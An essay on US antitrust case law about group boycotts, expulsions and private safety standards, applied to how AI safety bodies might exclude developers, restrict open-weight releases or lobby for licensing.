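A safety body that shares warnings among its members has to decide who can join, and one that enforces standards has to decide whom to expel. Either decision can hurt a company that needs what the members share, and the members are often its competitors.

A company acting alone can usually choose whom it does business with. A group boycott is a joint refusal by competitors to deal with a rival, or joint pressure on others not to deal with it. A developer that one cloud company turns away can go to another, unless rival developers have persuaded all the cloud companies to refuse.

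### The dressmakers' private court

In the 1930s, makers of expensive dresses had good reason to complain that other manufacturers were copying their designs, which had no patent or copyright, and selling the copies for less. They called this "style piracy" and fought it through a trade body, whose methods led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941).

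The Guild's 176 dress manufacturers sold more than 60% of women's garments that wholesaled for $10.75 or more. They refused to supply any shop that stocked copies. The Guild sent its members white cards with the names of cooperating shops and red cards with the names of the others. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut them off. Allied textile makers sold cloth only to dressmakers who took part.

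The Guild also built something like a legal system. Members registered their designs, paid "shoppers" inspected the stock in stores, and a tribunal decided whether a dress was a copy, subject to appeal. The Guild audited its members' books and fined those who sold to red-carded shops, in one case $1,500. It had also begun to limit members' discounts and ban members from retail advertising, though these rules had little to do with copying.

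The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Guild had wanted to prove that its programme was reasonable and protected designers, workers, shops and customers. The Court held that the FTC did not have to hear this evidence, because reasonable methods could not excuse the boycott, just as reasonable prices could not excuse price fixing. It also said the dressmakers could not have banded together to punish copying even if every state had made it unlawful. The Court called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules, courts and penalties. The Guild's careful procedure did not help it, because the Court objected to competitors running such courts at all.

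AI developers also have trouble with copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. Detecting copies is not a boycott, but the companies would be much closer to the Guild if they set up a panel to decide which models were copies and agreed to stop dealing with any cloud company that hosted one. A developer whose customer has broken its terms can cancel the account or sue.

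### Members who could keep out their rivals

More than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative that gathered news and shared it among its members. Members could not sell AP's news, or the ordinary local news they supplied to AP, to any other paper. A newspaper could join easily and for free if its town had no member, but joining was much harder if it would compete with one. Between 1900 and 1928, only six of the 100 applicants who faced a possible protest from an existing member got in.

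AP softened its rules in 1942, after complaints to the Justice Department, but a member could still object to a competitor's application. The applicant then needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10% of everything AP had collected from members in the same city and field since 1900. A new morning paper in New York would have owed more than $1.4 million.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held these rules illegal on their face. The newspapers had argued that nobody needed AP, because other agencies sold news and some papers managed without it. The Court did not require proof that AP's news was indispensable, because it was enough that the members had used their joint power to handicap their competitors.

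The modest remedy let AP keep restricting admission, but members had no power over the terms on which their direct competitors joined. AP also had to state in its rules that it would not consider how admitting an applicant might affect competition with members. A safety body could easily adopt the same rule by publishing its criteria and having independent staff apply them.

The Frontier Model Forum is selective, and Just Security notes that it has no startups or smaller companies among its members. But its published requirements on capability, safety reviews and funding are no stricter for applicants that compete with members. Courts have also declined to treat every selective club like AP. In a 2022 decision about the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, quoted on Go Syfert's page on *Associated Press v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished AP as a large organisation that explicitly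 excluded competitors and banned its members from dealing with outsiders.

### A dealer cut off without reasons

Harold Silver ran two small securities firms in Dallas, neither of them a member of the New York Stock Exchange. They traded "over the counter", meaning directly with other dealers rather than on an exchange. The over-the-counter market had no central source of prices, so dealers relied on private telephone wires that connected them at the flip of a switch. One of Silver's firms arranged wires to ten members of the Exchange. The Exchange's rules required it to approve these connections, and it gave temporary approval in the summer of 1958.

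On 12 February 1959, without warning Silver, the Exchange decided to withdraw its approval and told the members to disconnect the wires. The wires were gone by the beginning of March. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials repeatedly told him that the Exchange's policy was not to give reasons. Silver's side said that one firm soon stopped operating and the other kept only a much smaller business. Silver sued in April. He died before the case ended, and his widow continued it.

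In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court majority began by treating the disconnection as an ordinary group boycott, which would have been illegal per se. The members had never voted on Silver, but their action was collective because they had agreed to obey the Exchange when they joined. Their willingness to trade with him by other means did not excuse them, because they had jointly taken away a service he needed to compete. A developer that joins a safety body and promises to follow its rulings would be in the same position as those members.

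Unlike an ordinary trade association, however, the Exchange had a legal duty to regulate itself. Congress imposed that duty on exchanges in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, after they had failed to curb the abuses of the 1920s and early 1930s. The act required them to have rules that protected investors and punished misconduct. The Exchange could reasonably police its members' contacts with outsiders, because a dishonest dealer could cheat the members' customers.

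The trial judge had ruled for Silver, reasoning that this duty did not extend to members' over-the-counter business with outsiders. The appeals court thought that it did, and that the Exchange was therefore exempt from the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court about the duty but rejected the exemption.

Congress had written no antitrust exemption into the 1934 act. The Court would infer one only where the act could not work without it, and then "only to the minimum extent necessary". The Exchange's actions as a regulator were therefore immune only where a particular decision served the act's purposes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees exchanges, could ask for changes to the Exchange's rules but could not review how it applied them to one dealer. Unless courts applied antitrust law, nobody would check whether the Exchange had used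 its power to injure a competitor. The Court did not decide what would happen if an agency could review such decisions, a question that became important in later securities cases.

The Exchange could not show that disconnecting Silver served the act, because it had refused to explain its decision or hear his side. That refusal did nothing to protect investors. An exchange that has to state its charges is less likely to make ones it cannot support, the accused dealer may be able to correct a mistake, and a court can later see what the exchange acted on. The Exchange already gave hearings to its own members, so it could hardly argue that hearings took too long. It also feared that naming its informants would expose them to defamation suits, but the Court replied that defamation law gave them some protection and that the hearing could be private.

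The Exchange was therefore liable. It had disclosed most of its reasons during the lawsuit, but the Court never considered whether they were good.

Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan, objected strongly to that. He argued that a swindler cut off without a hearing could collect treble damages even if the exchange could prove the fraud with certainty. He pointed out that nearly all of an exchange's discipline involves an actual or threatened boycott, and that an exchange sometimes has to act fast. He would have protected any step an exchange took in good faith to carry out its duty under the act.

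Stewart was right that the damages could be undeserved, since a fair hearing might have led to the same disconnection. But his good-faith test would have been hard on small dealers, who would have had to show what officials were thinking when the officials would not tell them.

An AI safety body cannot use even the limited immunity in *Silver* today, because no federal statute orders AI developers to regulate themselves.

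### When a missing hearing does not matter

The Ninth Circuit later took *Silver* to mean that an industry cooperative commits a per se violation if it expels a member without fair procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985).

Northwest was a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops. Outsiders could buy from it at the same price as members, but members received a share of the profits as a yearly rebate. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific Stationery without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Northwest later said that Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific said the members were punishing it for running a wholesale business. Pacific had received about $10,000 in rebates that year, roughly 0.13% of its $7.6 million in sales.

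All seven justices who took part agreed that the lack of a hearing could not decide the case. If the expulsion was illegal per se, "no amount of procedural protection would save it", and if it was lawful, the lack of a hearing would not make it unlawful. The hearing had mattered in *Silver* because it helped determine how far the 1934 act displaced antitrust law. Northwest, unlike the exchange in *Silver*, had no duty to regulate anyone.

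The Court then noted that the boycotts judges had condemned under the per se rule often cut a rival off from a supply, facility or market it needed, as in *Radiant Burners*, where a gas industry association had refused to give a heater its seal of approval. The boycotting companies frequently dominated the market, and they generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more competitive. A buying cooperative, by contrast, lets small shops buy in bulk and needs some rules to function. The per se rule would apply to an expulsion only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Pacific had shown neither, so the rule of reason governed its claim.

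The *Northwest* test only determines whether a plaintiff can rely on the per se rule. A company that cannot meet the test can still try to prove, under the rule of reason, that its expulsion harmed competition. This reduces the apparent conflict with *Associated Press*, an earlier case in which the Court refused to ask whether AP's news was indispensable.

A missing explanation can still count as evidence. The Court said that if Northwest's stated reason was a pretext for punishing a competitor, a judge might infer an anticompetitive purpose. It added that continuing to deal with a company on much worse terms could be illegal per se if the difference severely handicapped the company.

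### When customers refuse to deal

A company's customers can also boycott it. The World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to keep its members' advertisements away from harmful content online. In August 2024 Elon Musk's social network X sued, alleging that a boycott had cost it billions of dollars. Webster (2024) reported in Fortune that GARM halted its activities two days later because it could not afford to fight the lawsuit.

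A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2026. A private plaintiff must show "antitrust injury", meaning a loss caused by harm to competition, not just lost business. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods in the case, quotes the judge's finding that X's only asserted harm was "that its customers collectively chose X's competitors". Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argued that this was too narrow, because buyers or sellers who band together to get better terms hurt the company on the other side of the deal even if none of its competitors is involved. Yun's example is the Washington lawyers' boycott. The appeals court never ruled on the point because X dropped its claims in a settlement, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*.

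The FTC treated the same programme as collusion. In April 2026 it alleged that advertising agencies had used GARM and another association to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", which stopped them competing over how best to protect their clients' advertisements. A website below the floor risked losing all advertising revenue from the agencies' clients. The six largest agencies are now under FTC orders not to agree on common brand safety standards. They settled, so no court has tested the allegations at trial.

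GARM closed 19 months before the judge dismissed X's case. The Frontier Model Forum's budget is also too small to cover a long antitrust defence without more money from its members. A safety body may therefore give in to an excluded company that would have lost in court.

### A suspended developer

In a hypothetical case, eight large AI developers run a safety body. Three of them also own cloud businesses, which together supply 70% of the computing power that companies rent to run AI models. A much smaller member makes an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. This member earns its money by running the model for businesses on rented machines, at a third of the large developers' prices.

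The body suspends the small developer, saying only that its safeguards are inadequate. Under the body's rules, the three cloud businesses stop hosting the developer. Insurers also begin to require membership, and many customers will not buy from an uninsured supplier.

On these facts the small developer has a strong case. Its competitors control most of the computing power it needs and have jointly cut it off from that supply. A court might well apply the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, the developer could point to customers who now have to pay three times as much. The body's main defence would be public safety, which courts do not accept as a reason for suppressing competition.

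**Market power.** If the three cloud businesses supply 10% of the computing power instead of 70%, the developer can move to another supplier, and its loss looks more like Pacific's missing rebate. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the developer would struggle to show harm to customers. It would have the same difficulty if a dozen similar models remained on sale at the same price. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026) describes a pharmacy that lost its suit over exclusion from a large benefits network partly because it had alleged harm to itself but not to consumers.

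**Who made the decision.** The result also changes if the body's rules do not mention hosting and one cloud company independently decides to host only members. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the per se rule against group boycotts does not cover a single buyer's choice of one supplier over another. A cloud company's independent choice of customers should be at least as safe. Insurers are also free to decide separately that members are better risks. If they agree to refuse everyone else, their partial exemption from federal antitrust law will not protect them, because it does not cover boycotts. The judge in X's case would have asked whether any of the developer's competitors took part. Those competitors run the body, but the developer would have to connect them to the insurers' decision.

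The body would have a much stronger case if cloud companies and insurers accepted a pass from an independent tester in place of membership, at a similar cost. The suspended developer could then take the test and keep its customers. Without that option, the body might argue that cloud hosting is not essential because anyone can download the model. A bank with its own data centre could run the downloaded model, but a ten-person firm probably could not, so the court would want to know who the customers are.

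Suppose the body explains its refusal in a written report, which shows that testers removed the model's safeguards in two hours and that the model then gave usable help with a dangerous virus. The report does not make the boycott lawful, but it shows the developer what to fix and makes it harder to prove that the safety concern was a pretext. If a large member's model had failed the same test without consequences, the developer could use the report as evidence against the body.

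Giving reasons for a suspension would matter far more if Congress required AI developers to regulate themselves and gave no agency power to review individual suspensions. The body could then claim the limited antitrust immunity recognized in *Silver*, but it would lose that immunity if it refused the suspended developer's request for reasons and a hearing, however dangerous the model was.

An appeal to a panel of rival developers adds little fairness, as the Fashion Guild's tribunals showed. An independent panel that can lift a suspension gives a court better evidence that the body was not protecting its members' sales. In an emergency, the body could suspend a developer first and hold the hearing within days. Acting this quickly is easier to justify before the developer releases the model, since nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

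**Justification.** Finally, suppose the body suspends the developer for leaking other members' confidential reports about jailbreaks. The body has a good reason to stop sending the developer reports, because members will not share weaknesses with a company that leaks them. Northwest's cooperative needed enforceable rules for similar reasons. But the leak does not justify cutting off the developer's computing power, since a company that cannot keep secrets may still run a safe model. The body would probably win if it only withdrew access to the reports, but would probably lose if it also had the cloud businesses stop hosting the model.

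## Safety standards and seals that keep rivals out

A safety body can shut a company out without expelling it, by writing a standard that the company's product cannot meet. Even if the standard is sensible and the committee acts in good faith, the company loses customers because its competitors voted on what counts as safe.

A private safety standard is an agreement about which products are acceptable. In oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a lawyer for a plastics company called private standards bodies "walking conspiracies" of competitors who decide whose products to let in. He added that courts allow them because good standards spread useful information and help competition.

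Few boiler buyers can tell whether a boiler will explode. If all boilers meet the same safety code, buyers can choose on price, and a newcomer can win customers who have never heard of it. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed earlier in the same case, reported about 32,000 standards from more than 420 private American organisations. Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason, and a 2004 statute limits the damages that some standards bodies face.

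AI already has standards of this kind. In 2023 the two main international standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company should manage AI risks, including who is responsible and what records to keep. Outside auditors certify companies that comply. In 2024 MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released AILuminate, a test that grades a chatbot's answers to thousands of hazardous prompts. A developer can still sell its models without using either, unless cloud companies, insurers or large customers start to require them.

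### A burner without gas

Radiant Burners made gas burners for heating homes and businesses. The American Gas Association, whose members included nearly all the country's gas utilities and hundreds of appliance makers, tested such products and awarded a seal of approval. It twice refused to give Radiant's burner the seal.

Radiant Burners, Inc.'s *Petitioner's Brief on the Merits* (1960) alleges that the company's direct competitors sat on the committee that judged the test results, and that the committee decided arbitrarily. According to the brief, the association called its programme of voluntary standards its "theme song" and told members that "we must all sing it in tune". The brief also alleges that utilities discouraged customers from buying burners without the seal, would not display those burners in their offices, and refused to supply gas for them if customers bought them anyway.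 Each utility had a legal monopoly, so the customer could not buy gas from anyone else.

Two lower courts dismissed the suit before trial. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co.* (1961). No court had tested the allegations, so the decision establishes only that Radiant would have a case if they were true.

Refusing gas did far more damage than refusing a seal, because customers can ignore a missing seal if they like the product, but nobody can use a gas burner without gas. Courts are much more tolerant of a body that only gives its opinion. Calkins (1988), in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, cites a case against the American Petroleum Institute over its certification of a part for oil wells. A federal appeals court ruled for the institute without a trial, finding no restraint on competition. Buyers were still free to use the part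 without the institute's approval.

By the same reasoning, a developer would struggle to sue over a poor AILuminate grade that its customers were free to ignore. It would have a much better claim if the large cloud companies had agreed to host only models with good grades.

### A letter about boilers

An insider can also misuse a good standard by controlling how a committee interprets it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the time its case reached the Supreme Court. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, since an overheated boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Then Hydrolevel introduced one with a time delay and, in early 1971, won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

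John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a response. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, worded to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent it. ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to Hardin, and he wrote the reply. He treated it as "unofficial", which let him avoid referring it to the full subcommittee.

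The reply went out on ASME stationery, signed by an ASME employee, and in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to use the letter. Hydrolevel learned of it months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James by then chaired the subcommittee, which voted to confirm part of the reply. The main committee also stood by the reply's intent. James's role in drafting the question became public only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

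In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, even though ASME was a non-profit and Hardin had not acted for its benefit. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the majority reasoned that customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation. If ASME were liable only for misconduct it knew about and approved, it would have a reason not to look for misconduct.

Justice Lewis Powell dissented. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had led to a judgment of more than $7 million, although the appeals court had since ordered the damages recalculated. McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000. Powell feared that standards bodies would protect themselves by no longer answering questions. ASME instead began publishing its answers, and closer review found a few that needed technical corrections.

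AI standards will need much interpretation because phrases such as "adequate safeguards" are vague. If a rule requires "expert testing" for biological risk, somebody has to decide whether a small developer's automated test qualifies. An engineer from a larger competitor could do a lot of damage by answering that question in a private email.

### Plastic pipe and 230 voters

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit, revises the National Electrical Code every three years. The Code lists the equipment that electricians may use, including conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, proposed adding a flexible plastic conduit that competed with steel. The listing mattered because 26 states had adopted the Code word for word, 19 had adopted it with changes, and private laboratories used it to certify products.

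An expert panel first rejected the plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979. The decision still needed the approval of the association's members at their annual meeting in May 1980. The association had about 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote in person.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members in time for the meeting. Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees, sales agents and a sales director's wife. The steel companies brought 230 voters, many of whom knew little about the subject, and directed them on the floor by walkie-talkie. Members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Without those 230 votes, it would have won by 390 to 164.

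Carlon appealed to the association's standards council and then to its board, and lost both times. It also asked for a temporary amendment, which the directors refused partly because they still had doubts about safety. The 1984 Code finally allowed the plastic conduit, but only in buildings of up to three storeys.

Carlon's parent company sued in 1981. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules, that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal, and that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after trebling.

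That award covered only the sales Carlon lost because customers trusted the Code, not those lost because states and cities had made the Code law. According to Calkins, Allied complained that Carlon had come up with this distinction only after the trial, but the higher courts accepted it, and it proved crucial. The trial judge had thrown out the verdict on the ground that Allied was, in effect, lobbying legislatures.

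### The protection for lobbying

Companies do not violate the Sherman Act by asking the government, even jointly, for a law that hurts their rivals. This rule is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

*Noerr* (1961) concerned a publicity campaign that eastern railroads ran against the trucking industry. The railroads planted material that appeared to come from independent citizens' groups, and the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court called some of the methods reprehensible but unanimously ruled for the railroads. It reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business rather than politics, and that elected officials need to hear what people want, even when their motives are selfish. A different reading of the act would also have raised problems under the First Amendment right to petition the government.

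*Pennington* (1965) is closer to the suspicion about AI companies. Large coal companies and the miners' union allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to a federal agency, so that small mines could not compete for the contracts. The Court held that a small operator could not recover damages for the Secretary's decision, even if the large companies and the union intended to drive small mines out of business.

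The doctrine has an exception for shams, in which a company uses the government's procedures to hurt a rival without wanting the result it requests. In a 1972 case, large trucking companies had allegedly tried to discourage rivals from applying for operating rights by opposing their applications regardless of merit. The exception is narrow. Since 1993, a lawsuit has counted as a sham only if no reasonable person could expect to win it and the company was using the litigation itself to hurt a competitor.

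Lobbying is not a sham merely because it is dishonest, since a lobbyist who lies may still want the law passed. Deception in a public campaign for legislation is protected, but Calkins notes that courts have been less forgiving of false statements to a judge or an agency deciding a particular case.

### Why a standards body is not a legislature

Allied argued that it had lobbied in the only place where lobbying could work, because state legislators were unlikely to rewrite 700 pages of electrical rules. In its words, "The road to Albany, Phoenix and Sacramento begins at the NFPA". Allied had a point, since so many states copied the Code word for word that most of the political decision happened at the association's meeting.

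The Supreme Court ruled against Allied in 1988, by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that companies that ask a government for a restriction are immune from antitrust damages for its effects. When the harm comes directly from private conduct, they are protected only if it was "incidental" to a valid effort to influence government. The truckers in *Noerr*, for example, lost some goodwill because of the railroads' publicity, a kind of harm that is hard to avoid in a public campaign. Carlon was claiming only for harm the Code did by itself, before or without any law, so Allied needed to show that this harm was incidental to valid lobbying.

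The Supreme Court held that Allied could not claim the antitrust immunity that protects lobbying the government. No government had given the fire association official authority, its members did not answer to the public, and many had a financial interest in the result. Besides arguing its case to the association, Allied had used its own voters to decide whether a competitor's product was acceptable. The majority called this "commercial activity with a political impact".

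The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had made a useful comparison with a 1962 case about vanadium, a metal used in steel. Canada had appointed a subsidiary of Union Carbide as its wartime purchasing agent, and Union Carbide allegedly used the subsidiary to shut a competitor out of the Canadian market. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying. The agencies argued that if the protection for lobbying did not cover influencing a private company that a government had appointed, it could not cover influencing a wholly private association.

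Carlon's lawyer compared Allied to the dressmakers of the Fashion Originators' Guild, arguing that their boycott would still have been illegal even if they had started it to encourage Congress to ban copying.

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the decision would damage a system that worked. The more than 400 private bodies that wrote model codes depended on companies that knew the products, and those companies might stay away if a vote could expose them to treble damages. White also complained that the majority repeatedly referred to the "context and nature" of an activity without explaining the phrase. Calkins agreed that it gave little guidance.

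The vagueness is a real problem, though the case left companies plenty of freedom to argue. Justice Antonin Scalia asked Carlon's lawyer what the steel makers could have done instead. The lawyer said they could have jointly published a pamphlet against plastic conduit and spoken against it at the meeting, even with a commercial motive, as long as their information was correct. He was less sure about just phoning existing members and urging them to attend, but thought it would probably have been lawful.

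The majority limited its ruling to cases in which a company with an economic interest helps decide a product standard for an association of market participants. In another case, a metal tank maker losing replacement sales persuaded the Western Fire Chiefs Association to discourage the relining of old tanks. Only public officials could vote in that association. The Ninth Circuit eventually ruled for the tank maker in 1994, because a relining company's losses came from local officials' decisions.

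### What fair procedures can do

In these cases, insiders exploited specific weaknesses, and a standards body can protect itself against most of them.

Open membership would have helped Radiant Burners if it had let manufacturers of new products help write the tests. But the fire association was open to almost everyone, which is how Allied could bring 155 people to the meeting. An open body therefore also needs to balance its members' interests. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, generally expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. For AI, the groups might be large developers, small developers, business customers, independent researchers and people who work on public safety. Sorting members into these groups is hard because a researcher may depend on a developer's grants and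 a cloud company may own part of a developer.

Hardin answered the letter himself, so a balanced committee would not have stopped him. Hydrolevel needed someone without a stake in the outcome to write the answer, and a chance to see it before customers did. Publishing decisions with reasons makes it much riskier to write a rigged interpretation. Publishing everything is harder with AI tests, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. MLCommons keeps many of its prompts secret for this reason. A testing body can still publish its method, show a developer examples of what its model got wrong, and let an independent tester check the rest.

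An appeal does little good if the people who made the original decision also rule on the appeal, as Hydrolevel found when James's subcommittee reviewed the complaint. Appeals also have to be quick. Carlon waited three years for the next edition of the Code, long enough for several generations of AI models. If a body wrongly fails a small developer's model and takes six months to correct the mistake, the developer may have lost its chance with that model.

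The last safeguard is to set criteria for performance rather than design. A design rule might require steel conduit, while a performance rule would set how long conduit must withstand a fire and how much toxic smoke it may give off. The performance rule leaves room for a material that nobody on the committee has thought of. A similar AI rule would require a model to resist certain attacks without specifying a particular brand of filter. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly assesses how a company manages risk, so it is neither kind of rule. That makes it flexible, but a company can keep excellent records and still have a dangerous model.

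A body could adopt all these procedures and still exclude a good product. Large companies can pay engineers to attend every meeting, while a developer with ten employees may have nobody to spare, so a formally balanced committee can rely mostly on drafts written by the large companies. Its independent experts may also be wrong, or may have trained at those companies and share their assumptions. Some companies have both an honest safety concern and a commercial reason to exaggerate it, as the jury thought Allied did, and no voting rule can separate the two motives.

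Good procedure mainly helps persuade a court that the committee chose the standard on its merits. It does not make an anticompetitive agreement lawful, as the Supreme Court explained in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*.

### Tests that only large developers can run

If an AI safety body required a laboratory trial for biological risk before every release, some developers could not comply. In such a trial, researchers recruit people with little training, give half of them the model, and see whether those people do better than the rest at practical tasks. This takes a laboratory, trained supervisors and months of work. The 322-question virology test that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund is fairly easy for a small developer to run, but a laboratory trial may reveal dangers that a written test misses.

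A costly laboratory test is not illegal just because small companies struggle to pay for it. Under the rule of reason, an excluded developer would have to show that the requirement harmed competition, for example by removing cheaper models that had kept prices down. The developer's case would be stronger if customers or cloud companies had agreed to require the test. The safety body would argue that only this test could find certain dangers, but *Professional Engineers* leaves courts little room to consider the safety of people who do not buy AI.

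The developer could also propose less restrictive alternatives. The body might require the laboratory trial only for models that score above a set level on the written test, since a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make one. Several small developers could share a laboratory, or a developer could rely on an earlier trial if its new model differed only slightly. If the body rejected all these options without explanation, and its committee consisted of companies that already owned laboratories, a court would have good reason to be suspicious. Whether the cost of a trial would drive small developers out is an empirical question.

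### A rule against releasing weights

A ban on open-weight models would exclude a whole category of product, as in the dispute over plastic conduit. Some developers earn money by running models on their own servers, and a free model that customers can download threatens that business. These developers also have a serious safety argument for a ban, since anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

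Incumbents have different interests. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, but Google and OpenAI have kept their most capable models closed. A ban on releasing the weights of only the most capable models would therefore do those two little harm and might put a competitor out of business. If developers agreed to such a ban among themselves, customers could also challenge it as collusion, since each developer would be promising not to offer a product that some customers want.

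A performance rule would be easier to defend. The body could give expert testers a fixed amount of time and computing power to attack a model in the form the developer plans to release. The testers would be allowed to retrain an open-weight model, as anyone who downloaded it could. A model that still gave no usable help with a dangerous virus would pass. The most capable open-weight models might fail this test more often than closed ones, but they would fail because the testers had demonstrated a danger.

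The electrical code eventually took a narrower approach too, when it allowed plastic conduit in buildings of up to three storeys. An AI body could similarly allow the release of weights of models below a certain level of dangerous capability. It would have to revisit that level often, because an outdated limit could keep out models that had become harmless compared with what everyone could already download.

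How members adopted the rule would also matter. They could publish evidence about the dangers of open weights and argue for a ban before a balanced committee. If a few closed developers instead paid for dozens of new memberships just before the vote, they would be repeating what Allied did, and sincerely believing in the danger would probably not be a defense.

### Asking for a licensing law

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Critics saw this as an attempt to keep newcomers out. Even if they were right, asking Congress for such a law is protected from antitrust liability, whether developers ask alone or jointly. The same protection covers Amodei's proposal for a federal law that would let the government block a dangerous release. If Congress passed a law that only the largest developers could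 satisfy, smaller rivals could complain to legislators or challenge the law itself, but they could not collect antitrust damages from the companies that lobbied for it.

The protection covers the request but not everything companies do while they wait for an answer. Developers that jointly asked Congress to ban a product and meanwhile agreed not to host it would be imposing the ban themselves. The Washington lawyers boycotted court appointments to get the government to raise their fees. The Supreme Court distinguished them from the railroads in *Noerr* because the lawyers had used a restraint of trade to get the legislation they wanted, while the railroads had only asked for legislation that would restrain trade.

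Once a licensing agency existed, companies could still misuse it. A large developer could lawfully oppose a competitor's application if it had real evidence that the model was unsafe. But if several large developers objected to every application from a newcomer without looking at the models, a court could treat the objections as a sham. Giving the agency false test results about a competitor would also be much riskier than exaggerating the dangers of AI in a newspaper advertisement.

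A law might require developers to meet a standard written by a private safety body, as many states did with the electrical code. Suppose the body's members rigged the vote on that standard, and a small developer lost $5 million in sales because customers trusted the standard and another $20 million after it became law. Under *Allied Tube*, the developer could seek treble damages for the $5 million but would probably recover nothing for the $20 million.

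## Whether safety rules would raise costs for smaller AI developers

A safety rule can hurt a small developer even if the vote on it was fair and the developer's model passes every test, because complying may take a far larger share of its income than of a large rival's. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect the companies want rules for this reason. Anthropic replies that its proposals burden the leading developers rather than their challengers.

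### Why a company might want a costly rule

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a large company can profit from a cost it also has to pay, as long as the cost falls more heavily on its rivals. They called this raising rivals' costs. If the rivals raise their prices or sell less, the large company can charge more, and it gains when its price rises by more than its own cost per unit. This strategy is less risky than selling below cost to bankrupt a competitor, because the company does not have to lose money first and the competitor does not have to close.

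The economist Oliver Williamson described an example from the *Pennington* coal case in 1968. Large mines used more machinery and fewer miners per ton of coal, so a wage rise across the industry cost them less per ton than it cost small mines.

George Stigler, who had explained why cartels break down, asked in 1971 why governments so often supply such rules. A few companies that each stand to gain millions have more reason to pay for lobbyists than millions of customers who each lose a few dollars. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The theory does not explain why Congress voted in 1978 to end the regulator's control of routes and fares even though most large airlines objected.

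Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the FTC, added in 1983 that such rules often have two kinds of supporter. Baptists wanted laws against Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. The Baptists could still be right about alcohol, but the bootleggers' profits were a reason to check the details of the law, since the two groups would want different things from it.

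An AI company can sincerely want safety rules and also benefit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but argues that he supports only the kinds of regulation that give Anthropic an advantage. Anthropic already does the testing and auditing that it wants the government to require, so the requirement would add little to its own costs, while companies without a testing department would have to build one.

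### A rule that costs $20 million a year

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year for testers, auditors and lawyers. A developer with annual revenue of $68 billion would be roughly the size of Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). The rule would cost that developer about 0.03% of its revenue, compared with 10% for a developer with revenue of $200 million. If the smaller developer had been making a profit of $16 million, it would now lose $4 million.

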